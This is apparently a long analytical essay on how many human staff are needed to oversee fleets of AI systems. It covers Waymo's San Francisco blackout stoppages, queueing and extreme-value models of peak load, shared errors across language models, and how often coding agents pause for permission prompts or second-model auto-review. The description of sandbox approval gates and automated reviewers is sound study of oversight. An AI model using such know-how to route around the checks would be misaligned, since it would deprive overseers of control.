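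Waymo detected the first signal outages at about noon, and its cars handled them without notable difficulty for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began returning some cars to the depot, only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

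City officials described a faster start. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately" as the city went dark. The two accounts may be consistent, because KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) places the main loss of power in the evening, and Waymo wrote only that some signals had failed by noon. The timing matters for planning because, if the outage grew over five hours, someone watching the power grid would have had plenty of warning, but someone watching only the request queue would have had almost none.

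The city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems.

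### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event, which is a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, some of which had already parked out of the way. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two other cases.

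Some accounts count the stops as separate vehicles. KQED wrote of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA also put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. Only 829 cars were in the area, so each stopped nearly twice on average, and at least 764 of the stops were repeats. The total over eleven hours differs from the load, which is the number of cars waiting at any moment. A car that stops four times adds four to the total but never more than one to the load.

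The total is also a rough measure of how much help the cars needed. Waymo said that it includes stops caused by congestion, other people's erratic driving and routine events such as a crowded merge, and that nobody can be certain a car needed the assistance it got unless an expert reviews the stop. But the total leaves out requests that an agent answered within two minutes, which also add to the oversight load.

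### The peak nobody has published

Waymo has published neither the largest number of cars waiting at once nor the length of the waits, both of which an analyst would need to fit or check a tail model. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, its representative declined to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the count of stops but maintained that its other stoppage data were confidential. At the March hearing its staff declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

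The published figures give little information about the peak number of cars stopped at once, but they can be used to estimate the average. This equals the number of stops times their average length, divided by the length of the period. The next table applies this formula to the 1,593 stops under different assumptions about when they happened and how long they lasted.

| If all the stops fell between | Average stop 2 min | Average stop 10 min | Average stop 20 min |
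|---|---|---|---|
| Noon and 11 pm | 5 | 24 | 48 |
| 5 pm and 11 pm | 9 | 44 | 89 |
| 5 pm and 5:55 pm | 58 | 290 | 579 |

Two minutes is the shortest average the definition allows, so at least five cars were stopped at the same time at some point. The only firm upper limit on that number is 829. The peak was probably well above five, given the backlog Waymo described, but a range from five to 829 is too wide to help decide how many agents to employ.

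### Seventy agents

Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, including a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency responders. The company has not published the number on duty during the blackout. If it was also 70, and all of them had worked only on the blacked-out area, each agent would have had about twelve cars to cover.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Suppose that every crossing had needed a confirmation and that each confirmation took an agent one minute (both assumptions are invented). The crossings would have kept about 11 agents busy if they were spread evenly over eleven hours, but about 117 if they all came within one hour. Under these assumptions, the daily total was manageable, and whether the staff could cope depended on the timing. Waymo blamed a "concentrated spike" in requests.

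Once requests come in faster than the agents can answer them, the load grows by a much larger percentage than the request rate. Suppose 70 agents each answer one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, about 60 cars are receiving help and hardly any are waiting. At 75 requests a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 55 minutes, 70 cars are receiving help and 275 are waiting, so the load is 345, almost six times as high as before, from a 25% increase in requests.

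A real queue would grow somewhat more slowly, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. But waiting cars can also add to the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that pictures of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others, so an agent might have to free certain cars before others could move. He also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have compounded the delays beyond what a shortage of agents would explain.

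### What the earlier record could have told a tail model

If a Waymo analyst had fitted a GPD to the fleet's hourly peak loads up to the end of November 2025, the record would have covered more than two years, since California approved the commercial service in August 2023. The data would have included some power failures, because the confirmation rule had already been in use during smaller outages. The fitted tail would have reflected these failures and might have been quite heavy as a result.

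A curve fitted to the loads from smaller outages still could not have been trusted for a blackout of this size. The agents kept up in those outages, so the loads showed how many requests a dark traffic signal produces but not how a backlog builds. There is no particular reason to expect the curve to continue smoothly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. The analyst could partly get around this by modelling the requests and simulating the queue, but the requests are also hard to extrapolate. Whether a third of the city loses power depends on substations, and two years of robotaxi logs contain almost no information about how often substations catch fire.

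The record was too short to give a precise estimate of how often such blackouts happen. August 2023 to December 2025 is about 28 months. If no comparable blackout happened in that time before this one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/28 per month on the chance of one, or more than one a year. So even a record with no blackouts would not have ruled out an annual event. With the December blackout included, the record has one event in 28 months. If such events arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from one every five months to one every 92 years. The record would also contain only one observation of how large the load gets.

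A better estimate would have started from the cause of the requests, a power outage. PG&E's outage history goes back much further than Waymo's request logs, and Waymo knew how many of its cars were in each part of the city. An analyst could have assumed a blackout across a third of San Francisco on a Saturday evening, then multiplied the number of cars in that area by a range of guesses for the share waiting for help at once. With 829 cars, even 10% gives a load of 83. This estimate would have been crude, but it would have raised the possibility of more cars waiting than there were staff to help them. Goodall's lockdown calculation for Boston had used the same kind of reasoning a year earlier.

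The tail model might still have been good for ordinary evenings. But its bound would have needed an explicit exclusion, such as "at most 60 cars waiting, barring a citywide power failure", and someone would have had to plan for such a failure separately.

Waymo forecasts demand in some way. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the March hearing that the company makes a "very detailed analysis on the demand for such requests" and can increase the supply of agents accordingly. A colleague could not say how many extra staff the company had hired to handle surges.

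### How the fixes change the process

Waymo described two main technical changes in its January filing. The first, which was already in use, is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. The second is a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context for dead signals so that they send fewer requests about them.

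In the example with 75 requests a minute, the queue grew by five cars a minute. If an alert at 5:00 pm led the company to stop the surge by 5:10 instead of 5:55, the queue would peak at 50 cars instead of 275. Region marking could reduce the number of requests before they reach the queue. If it cut them by a third, from 75 to 50 a minute, 70 agents could keep up and no lasting queue would form.

Both changes are improvements, but they make the old record a worse guide to the future. A model fitted to loads from before the changes would probably overstate the effect of the next power failure. An analyst could try to correct for this by replaying old outages with fewer requests per dark signal, but the size of the reduction would be a guess until another large outage tested it. The analyst could not simply delete the blackout from the record either, because an earthquake, which Koopman raised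 as a worse case, might also stop many cars for reasons unrelated to traffic lights. The region mark also adds a small risk, since one wrong mark would affect every car in the region at once.

The rest of the operation keeps changing too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported in November that the company had stopped freeway driving nationwide after a ban in California. Waymo had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, and ending them presumably changes the mix of requests. In its filing, Waymo opposed a fixed standard for how quickly customer support must answer passengers, partly because staffing and response times may vary as fleets grow and as the cars learn to handle more situations alone. This is a reasonable point about regulation, and also a good reason to doubt that any long record from such a fleet is stationary.

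### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

Two later mass stoppages had different causes, and the December fixes would have done little for either.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article written 100 days later, puts the number at about 80 to 100 cars, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu has at least 100. According to the article, the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety strategy of stopping on the spot. Several other vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, unable to get effective help through the emergency button or the phone in the car.

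The police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not published the specific cause by September, a month after the cars returned to some outlying districts. If the communication link did fail, extra remote agents would not have helped, because they could not have connected to the cars. The load that mattered would have been the number of cars needing someone on the spot, and it would have jumped almost at once, without the gradual rise in requests that Waymo's new alert is meant to detect.

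On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic around the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, after the Independence Day fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that some ran out of power and needed towing. Popa (2026) wrote in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that the cars blocked traffic for hours. A remote agent can advise a car on how to get around an obstacle but can't recharge its battery, so a company needs one bound on requests to agents and another on cars that need a tow truck.

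The date of the fireworks was known years in advance, unlike the date of a substation fire. A model that treats all days as interchangeable gives 4 July the same chance of a high load as a quiet weekday, and a 417-day record contains that date only once or twice. An operator can do better by handling such days separately, for example by keeping cars out of the area or charging them beforehand.

Two companies had three mass stoppages within about six and a half months, one from a power failure, one from an apparent communication failure and one from a traffic jam. A record that included any one of them would have been of little use for predicting the other two.

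### Rules on capacity

Regulators have mostly responded with limits on waiting times. Since 1 July 2026, under a law passed in 2024, robotaxi companies in California must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds. The 53-minute hold during the blackout was more than 100 times as long. In October, Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* on a new state rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. To meet such limits reliably, a company needs a reasonable estimate of its peak load, though neither rule specifies how many agents it must have.

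An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles at all times. For Waymo's fleet of 3,000 vehicles, that would mean 600 people instead of about 70, although the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analysis notes that it is unclear how many vehicles are operating at any given time. The analysis supports the ratio with a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that five to seven vehicles is the best number for one person to supervise and that one person can cope with nine for short periods.

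That study concerned people who watch vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's agents respond to requests, so its results do not easily apply to them. A fixed ratio also does not depend on how many cars need help at once. One agent for every five cars would leave most agents idle on a normal evening. In the blackout it would have meant about 166 agents for 829 cars, which may or may not have been enough. The industry's trade association argued that the legislature should not set ratios at all and should first see how the 30-second rule worked.

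The digest of the final law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), does not include the ratio. Instead, manufacturers must maintain enough communications capacity for "the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperations sessions". This comes close to requiring a bound on the oversight load, but much depends on what counts as a session. If a session begins only when an agent picks up a request, a company with 70 agents who each help one car at a time never has more than 70 sessions, however many cars are waiting. If the maximum includes every car that could need a session at the same moment, the company has to estimate peak demand for help, which Waymo has not disclosed for the blackout.

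China has put more weight on reducing the need for help. It suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the Wuhan event, then restored them (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle situations on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A fleet that met this requirement would have a lower peak load in an event like Wuhan's, although people might still need to collect the cars.

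The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no US federal standards for remote assistance. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports but sets no requirement for remote-assistance capacity. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had asked the commission for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for local authorities to get data on the number, location and duration of stoppages on request. With the durations, outsiders could at least replace the guesses in the table above with an actual average.

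Some data will also come from Senate Bill 1246, which will require manufacturers to report every quarter on how they responded to fleetwide failures and immobilised cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles will publish summary statistics. The law's provisions take effect on 1 July 2028.

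## Help centres when requests arrive in batches

The San Francisco blackout was a shared cause of help requests from hundreds of cars. A fleet whose requests have no shared cause provides a baseline for measuring how much such a cause changes the tail of the load distribution.

### Three thousand independent instances

Suppose that 3,000 instances each need help 1% of the time, independently of one another. (The 1% is invented, and about fifty times the rate that Goodall assumed for American cars, but it keeps the numbers readable.) The load at any moment then follows a binomial distribution. With $N$ instances that each need help with probability $p$, the chance that exactly $k$ of them need it is

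$$P(L = k) = \binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k},$$

with mean $Np = 30$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 5.4$.

If the load is independent from hour to hour, an operator who checks it once an hour would find it at 56 or more about once in ten years. Each check has about a one in 4 billion chance of finding it at 70 or more, which would happen about once in 440,000 years.

Independence also means that a larger fleet needs less spare staff relative to its average load, because the standard deviation of the load grows only with the square root of the fleet size. With 30,000 instances, the average load is 300 and the ten-year level is about 376, which is 25% above the average, compared with 87% for the small fleet.

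### One shock per thousand hours

Now add a common shock. In one hour per thousand, chosen at random, something goes wrong that makes each instance need help with probability 0.3 instead of 0.01. About 900 instances need help in such an hour, with a standard deviation of 25. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is the chance of a shock and $q = 0.3$ the share of instances that it affects, then

$$P(L \ge x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P\{\text{Bin}(N,p) \ge x\} + \varepsilon\,P\{\text{Bin}(N,q) \ge x\}.$$

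The next table turns these probabilities into the average time between hours with a load of at least $x$.

| Load of at least | Independent fleet | Fleet with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86 days | 28 days |
| 60 | 140 years | 42 days |
| 70 | 440,000 years | 42 days |
| 800 | practically never | 42 days |
| 900 | practically never | 82 days |
| 950 | practically never | 5 years |

For any level between about 60 and 800, the chance of passing it is the chance of a shock, so a more precise binomial calculation for ordinary hours would not improve the estimate. The average load has risen only from 30.0 to 30.9, so a monthly report of averages would barely show the difference.

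The ten-year level of the fleet with shocks is about 957, and it depends much more on the size of a shock than on its frequency. If shocks came once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, the level would only fall to about 930. If each shock affected 40% of instances instead of 30%, it would rise to more than 1,200. Operators therefore need to know roughly what share of the fleet one cause can stop, which they can't learn from data on ordinary hours.

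### A perfect fit to the wrong fleet

A record of 1,000 hours covers about six weeks. The chance that it contains no shock is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%.

Suppose the operator has such a record. Its highest load is probably about 49, and about 32 of its hours have loads above 40. A GPD fits these 32 loads well and gives a ten-year level near 60. Even with a scale of 2.5 and a shape of 0.3, which is towards the top of the plausible range for 32 exceedances, the estimate rises only to about 120, while the true ten-year level is 957.

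The fit is excellent because every hour in a record without a shock is an ordinary binomial draw. A fleet that never has shocks would produce the same kind of data, so no plot or test of fit can distinguish the two fleets. The only evidence in the record is the absence of a shock, and it is weak. A fleet that never has shocks always produces a shock-free record, while the fleet that can have shocks does so 37% of the time, so the record multiplies the odds in favour of the fleet without shocks by only 2.7.

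The next 1,000 hours have a 63% chance of containing a shock. So in nearly one case in four (0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23), the operator will collect a record with no shocks, set staffing from it, and have a shock within the following six weeks.

If the record does contain a shock, the analyst can at least see the problem, because the highest load is around 900, the second highest is around 49, and no smooth curve fits both well. The analyst can then model ordinary hours and shocks separately, although a single shock is little evidence of how large others might be.

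A longer record is more likely to include this particular shock. The chance that 10,000 hours contain none is about one in 22,000. But a 10,000-hour record has a 37% chance of missing a shock that comes once every 10,000 hours on average, and that chance is the same whenever the average interval between shocks equals the length of the record.

### From one request to many tasks

Queueing theory has a model for requests that arrive in batches, and remote support for driverless cars prompted some of the recent work on it. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) describes a form of help called look-ahead assistance. A car that detects trouble ahead sends its current state to a support centre, where software simulates many versions of what might happen next. Remote operators each choose a path for one simulated future, and the car receives all the answers before it reaches the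 trouble. One request therefore occupies many people at once. Giving the same scenario to several operators makes the answers more reliable but also makes the batch larger.

The mathematics does not depend on why the tasks arrive together, so a batch can also be 900 cars that stop because of one fault. The requests do not have to be exactly simultaneous. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, by the same three researchers, covers two kinds of burst. In one, an outside event sets off requests at a rate $\alpha$ until it ends, after an average time of $1/\beta$. In the other, each request sets off further requests in the same way, as when one stopped car blocks another. If both rates grow while $\alpha/\beta$ stays fixed, the burst gets shorter but the distribution of its size does not change. A manager who sets staffing for hours at a time can therefore treat a burst that lasts minutes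 as approximately a batch.

In the second kind, each request directly causes $\alpha/\beta$ others on average, so a burst contains $1/(1-\alpha/\beta)$ requests on average, including the first. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average burst from two requests to ten.

### The batch-arrival queue

In the model, batches arrive at random times $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ and the $i$th batch contains $B_i$ requests. The average batch size is proportional to a number $n$. The centre has $cn$ agents, who take requests in order of arrival, and the queue has no length limit. The time an agent spends on a request is random, and $\bar G(s)$ is the chance that it exceeds $s$. Every agent is busy when the oversight load reaches $cn$. The manager wants the smallest $c$ for which this happens at most a small fraction of the time.

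Suppose first that there are always enough agents, so that nobody waits. If a batch of 1,000 requests arrived $s$ minutes ago, the law of large numbers says that very nearly $1{,}000 \times \bar G(s)$ of them are still in progress. The randomness of individual requests averages out within a large batch, and the only randomness left is in when the batches come and how large they are. Daw and colleagues proved that, as $n$ grows, the load divided by $n$ converges to

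$$\psi_t = \sum_{i:\,A_i \le t} M_i\,\bar G(t - A_i),$$

for a system that starts empty, where $M_i$ is the size of the $i$th batch in units of $n$. This is a *shot noise process*: it jumps up when a batch arrives and then declines along a fixed curve.

With a limited staff, the limit is a *storage process*, a model that mathematicians developed for dams. Rain raises the reservoir suddenly and the water drains out gradually. If handling times are exponential with rate $\mu$, the level between two batches changes at the rate

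$$\frac{d\psi_t}{dt} = -\mu\,\min(\psi_t,\, c).$$

The level decays exponentially below $c$, where every request has an agent, but can only fall linearly above $c$, where all the agents are busy.

Since the limit is still random, a staff of $cn$ leaves some fixed chance that every agent is busy, however large $n$ becomes. If the batches double in size, the manager has to double the staff to keep that chance the same.

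### Why the square-root rule fails

Call centres normally enjoy an economy of scale. If callers arrive independently and the average load is $R$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{R}$, so a staff of

$$R + \delta\sqrt{R}$$

keeps the chance of waiting roughly constant for a given $\delta$. With $\delta = 2$, an average load of 100 needs 120 agents and one of 400 needs 440. The spare staff falls from 20% of the load to 10%.

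Batches change the standard deviation. If batches of fixed size $n$ arrive at random at rate $\lambda$, handling times are exponential and nobody has to wait, then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\lambda n}{\mu}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\lambda n}{\mu}\cdot\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

A load that averages 30 has a standard deviation of 5.5 if requests arrive singly, 13 if they arrive in tens and 39 if they arrive in hundreds. If requests arrive in tens and the average load doubles to 60 because there are twice as many batches, the standard deviation rises by 41%, in line with the square-root rule. If the load doubles because the batches are twice as large, the standard deviation rises by 95%, so the centre needs almost twice as many spare staff.

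*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* shows that two plausible shortcuts give the wrong number of agents. Applying the ordinary formula to the number of requests per hour, as if they came singly, gives too few because it ignores the fact that requests arrive together. Working out the staff needed for single requests arriving at the rate of the batches, then multiplying by the batch size $n$, gives too many because it treats the centre as $n$ separate queues whose agents cannot help one another.

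For batches of 100, an average load of 30, and a target of having all agents busy at most 1% of the time, the first shortcut gives 45 agents, the second gives 300, and the storage process gives about 170. With 170 agents, each is busy less than a fifth of the time. Even so, about one batch in six arrives when fewer than 100 agents are free, so some of its requests have to wait.

As that last figure shows, the share of time during which every agent is busy is a poor target when shocks are rare. Suppose 100 agents serve the fleet of 3,000, each request takes five minutes, and a shock adds 900 requests at once. All the agents are busy for about one hour in every thousand, which easily meets a 1% target, but roughly 830 instances have to wait when each shock begins. An operator who cares about the worst moment needs a bound on the peak as well as on the average time spent above capacity.

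### What happens as a fleet grows

Most fleets will have both more incidents and larger ones as they grow. The batch-arrival paper covers the range between the two extremes with a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1. If the total flow of requests grows in proportion to $m$, the batch size grows like $m^{\nu}$ and the number of batches like $m^{1-\nu}$. The right staffing is then

$$\frac{\lambda n m}{\mu} + \delta\, m^{(1+\nu)/2},$$

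where $\lambda$ and $n$ are now the arrival rate and batch size at $m = 1$. At $\nu = 0$ this is the square-root rule, and at $\nu = 1$ the spare staff grows as fast as the fleet. If $m$ grows a hundredfold, the spare staff grows 10-fold at $\nu = 0$, about 32-fold at $\nu = 0.5$ and 100-fold at $\nu = 1$.

For values of $\nu$ strictly between the extremes, the load is approximately normal once $m$ is large enough. At $\nu = 1$ it never becomes normal, and its upper tail is heavier than a normal curve's. In that case, a manager who adds two or three standard deviations to the mean would be wrongly assuming a normal load, even if both estimates are correct.

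The researchers checked the formula by simulating systems with a total flow of 100,000 requests per unit of time. When requests came in batches of ten instead of singly, the system needed nearly 700 more agents, on top of about 100,000, to perform as well. When all the growth was in the batch size, even nearly twice as many agents performed worse than the original staff had with single requests. Small batches therefore require relatively few extra agents in a large system, but batches that grow in step with the system are a much bigger problem.

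Which case applies to a robotaxi company depends on how it expands. If it enters new cities, local power failures affect its fleet more often, but each stops about as many cars as before, so $\nu$ is near 0 for that cause. If it puts twice as many cars on the same streets, each failure stops twice as many. A faulty software update can reach every car at once, so it has $\nu = 1$ wherever the cars are, unless the company releases updates to a small part of the fleet at a time.

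This also explains why the early and late versions of the work differ in tone. The 2020 preprint combined California's disengagement reports with data on driving and taxis, and concluded that remote support already needed far fewer people than a safety driver in every car. In that preprint, batch size depends on the assistance method, so it does not have to grow with the fleet. The later version warns that if the number of tasks per incident grows with the fleet, remote support's proportional advantage over safety drivers does not increase as the fleet expands. That advantage could still be large, since a staff proportional to the fleet could mean one agent per fifty cars. But if a shock stops 30% of the fleet and no car can wait, the ratio would be about one agent for every three cars.

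The model assumes that handling times within a batch are independent, so a few slow requests average out against quick ones. A real shock may well break this assumption. If a fault makes all 900 requests slow, there are no quick ones to offset them. The researchers expect their results to hold under weak dependence and simulated the effects of dependence, but an operator should probably assume that requests in a crisis take longer than usual.

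### Contact tracing in New York

The version of *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* published in *Management Science* in 2025 applies the theory to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City. Tracers called people who had tested positive and then the people whom they had met. Each case was a request for a tracer's time, and many cases could reach the agency at once.

National guidance recommended 30 tracers per 100,000 people, or about 2,400 for a city of 8 million. According to CIDRAP's *Two early US programs successfully traced COVID case contacts*, the city kept a larger workforce than that, and a case study of the programme credited this with helping it keep up with new cases. Daw, Hampshire and Pender also found significant benefits from staffing above the recommendation. A standard based on population implicitly assumes a steady flow of cases, so it can seem ample on average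 and still be too low when cases arrive in large batches.

They also found that the agency might have done better by changing how the data arrived. Suppose that a laboratory sends files of 1,000 cases at random times, and switches to files of 100 sent ten times as often. By the variance formula above, the load keeps the same average, but its standard deviation falls by about two thirds. Sending the smaller files at regular intervals would reduce it further. This is cheaper than hiring, but it works only if somebody controls the batches. A robotaxi company can stagger its software updates or its cars' return to the depot, but not the requests that follow a power failure.

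### Maxima of counts

Loads are whole numbers, which causes a theoretical difficulty even for the fleet without shocks. The maxima of Poisson or binomial counts have no limiting extreme value distribution.

For counts with no upper limit, Hitz and colleagues give a condition that a distribution must satisfy before the limit theorems can apply:

$$\frac{P(X > u+1)}{P(X > u)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } u \to \infty.$$

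In other words, a load that has reached a level far out in the tail must be almost certain to go at least one unit higher. Under a Poisson distribution, that probability instead falls towards zero as the level rises. With a mean of 30, a load that has reached 50 has a 57% chance of being at least 51. The chance of at least one more is 42% at 70 and about 10% at 300. As the record gets longer, the maximum therefore becomes almost certain to be one of two neighbouring whole numbers, and the pair keeps moving up. Shifting and rescaling the maximum cannot turn its distribution into a smooth curve.

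The binomial fails for another reason. If the operator waited long enough, all 3,000 instances would need help in the same hour, and the maximum would then stay at 3,000. The chance of that is $10^{-6000}$ per hour, so the operator can ignore it. For loads that matter here, the binomial is close to a Poisson with mean 30. The chance that 70 or more instances need help in the same hour is 2.6 in 10 billion under the binomial and 3.4 in 10 billion under the Poisson.

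The usual repair is the discrete GPD, which treats the count as a continuous quantity rounded down. Let $H(y)$ be the probability that an ordinary GPD with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ gives to an excess of at most $y$. If $X$ has reached the threshold $u$, the chance that it equals $u + k$ is approximately

$$p(k) = H(k+1) - H(k), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The probabilities for $k$ and above sum to $1 - H(k) = (1 + \xi k/\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$, so return levels are as easy to calculate as before. For $\xi = 0$, the probability of exactly $k$ becomes $(1 - e^{-1/\sigma})\,e^{-k/\sigma}$. This is a geometric distribution, so the chance of going at least one unit higher is the same whatever value has already been reached.

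For the fleet without shocks, a geometric tail fitted to loads of 41 or more has a scale of about 2.4. The load reaches 41 in 3.2% of hours, or 2,768 times in ten years, so the ten-year level is $41 + 2.4 \times \ln 2{,}768$, or about 60. The exact answer is 56. The estimate is slightly high because the geometric tail shrinks by the same proportion at each higher load, while the Poisson-like tail shrinks by a growing proportion. In the theory of Hitz and colleagues, the scale for a Poisson distribution shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, so a scale estimated at 41 is too large at 55.

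Their theory also requires $\xi \ge 0$ and unbounded counts, so it cannot justify estimating a ceiling and, strictly, does not cover a fleet of fixed size. Neither restriction matters much while loads are far below the number of instances.

An error of four instances is tolerable. The discrete GPD corrects for rounding, but the estimate from the shock-free record was off by about 900 for an unrelated reason. If anything, common shocks make the counting problem less serious. In the fleet with shocks, a load that has reached 300 is practically certain to reach 301, because only a shock could have taken it that far. If shocks varied widely in size, from a few cars to most of the fleet, the upper tail could look smooth over the range that matters, and an ordinary GPD might fit it if the record contained enough shocks.

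### How far AI systems fail together

The shocks discussed so far, such as a power failure, come from outside the AI instances. Instances that run the same model may also fail together because they have the same weaknesses. Recent measurements of shared errors mostly compare different models, and have shown that these models share many errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that three language models, including the older GPT-4o, made in forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data made almost no difference. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.2 independent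 ones would.

On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, though, at least one of the 15 was right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors if they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. More accurate models would therefore send fewer requests, but perhaps in larger batches.

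None of these three studies measured copies of a single model. Copies are presumably at the far end of the trend, since they share a developer, architecture and training, and differ only in their inputs and the randomness of their answers. But the studies gave every model the same questions, whereas two robotaxis on different streets usually face different situations. The correlation of 0.77 therefore cannot be used directly to calculate oversight load.

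A fleet can be dangerous even when the correlation between its instances is tiny. In the fleet with one shock per thousand hours, the correlation between any two instances' need for help is only 0.008. That correlation also doesn't determine the tail. Another fleet of 3,000 might have an average load of 3 in half of all hours and 58 in the other half. It would have the same overall average and the same correlation, but its ten-year level would be about 92, compared with 957 for the fleet with shocks. An operator needs to know how often one situation reaches many instances at once, and what share of them then need help.

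Shared weaknesses affect the second quantity. Suppose that once per thousand hours, on average, the whole fleet meets an unfamiliar situation, such as a website redesign that confuses software agents, and that each instance has a 30% chance of getting stuck. If instances get stuck independently, about 900 of them need help each time. If they are identical copies that all react the same way, 30% of these situations stop all 3,000 and the rest stop none. The average load is the same, but the peak is more than three times as high. The peak also occurs only once per 3,333 hours on average, so a 1,000-hour record has a 74% chance of containing none.

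However, an error does not always lead to an intervention request. In the law test, models that agreed on a wrong answer caused no alarm. If a company sends a case to a person only when two models disagree, shared errors reduce the oversight load and let more mistakes through, so a low load is a poor sign of safety. If the company uses a second model to resolve requests before they reach a person, that model may help least during a shock, when many instances are stuck on a problem it cannot solve either.

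## Software agents that wait for a person

Most software agents have no control centre like Waymo's. The person who gives a coding agent its task usually answers its requests too, often while other agents are running. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. A company can also send many agents' requests to one team of reviewers, and it then has much the same staffing problem as a robotaxi company has with its remote staff.

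### Prompts, questions and flagged actions

Permission prompts come from fixed rules. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits what it can change or reach. Its documentation page *Auto-review* lists steps that need approval, such as running a command with wider permissions, making a network request that the sandbox blocks, editing files outside the permitted folders or visiting a new website. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before every file change and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

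Agents ask questions when they lack something they need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops on its own, using 500,000 completed turns (stretches of work between user messages). The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval.

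A flagged action is one that a rule or a second model has classified as too risky to run without a person, such as a large payment by a purchasing agent.

An agent that has finished its task also sits idle until someone gives it another, but it isn't part of the oversight load because it doesn't need help. A log that records only idle time doesn't show which idle agents need help.

### How often agents stop

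The most detailed count of permission prompts comes from OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but a second Codex agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven, so only three of the 10,000 actions ended in a request to a person. The researchers call the numbers illustrative because the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

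Questions are also fairly rare. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. With an average of about 13 user prompts per session, that is roughly two questions in every five sessions. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after about 46%. Interruptions take up the same person's time as questions do, but they are not intervention requests, because the agent could have continued without them.

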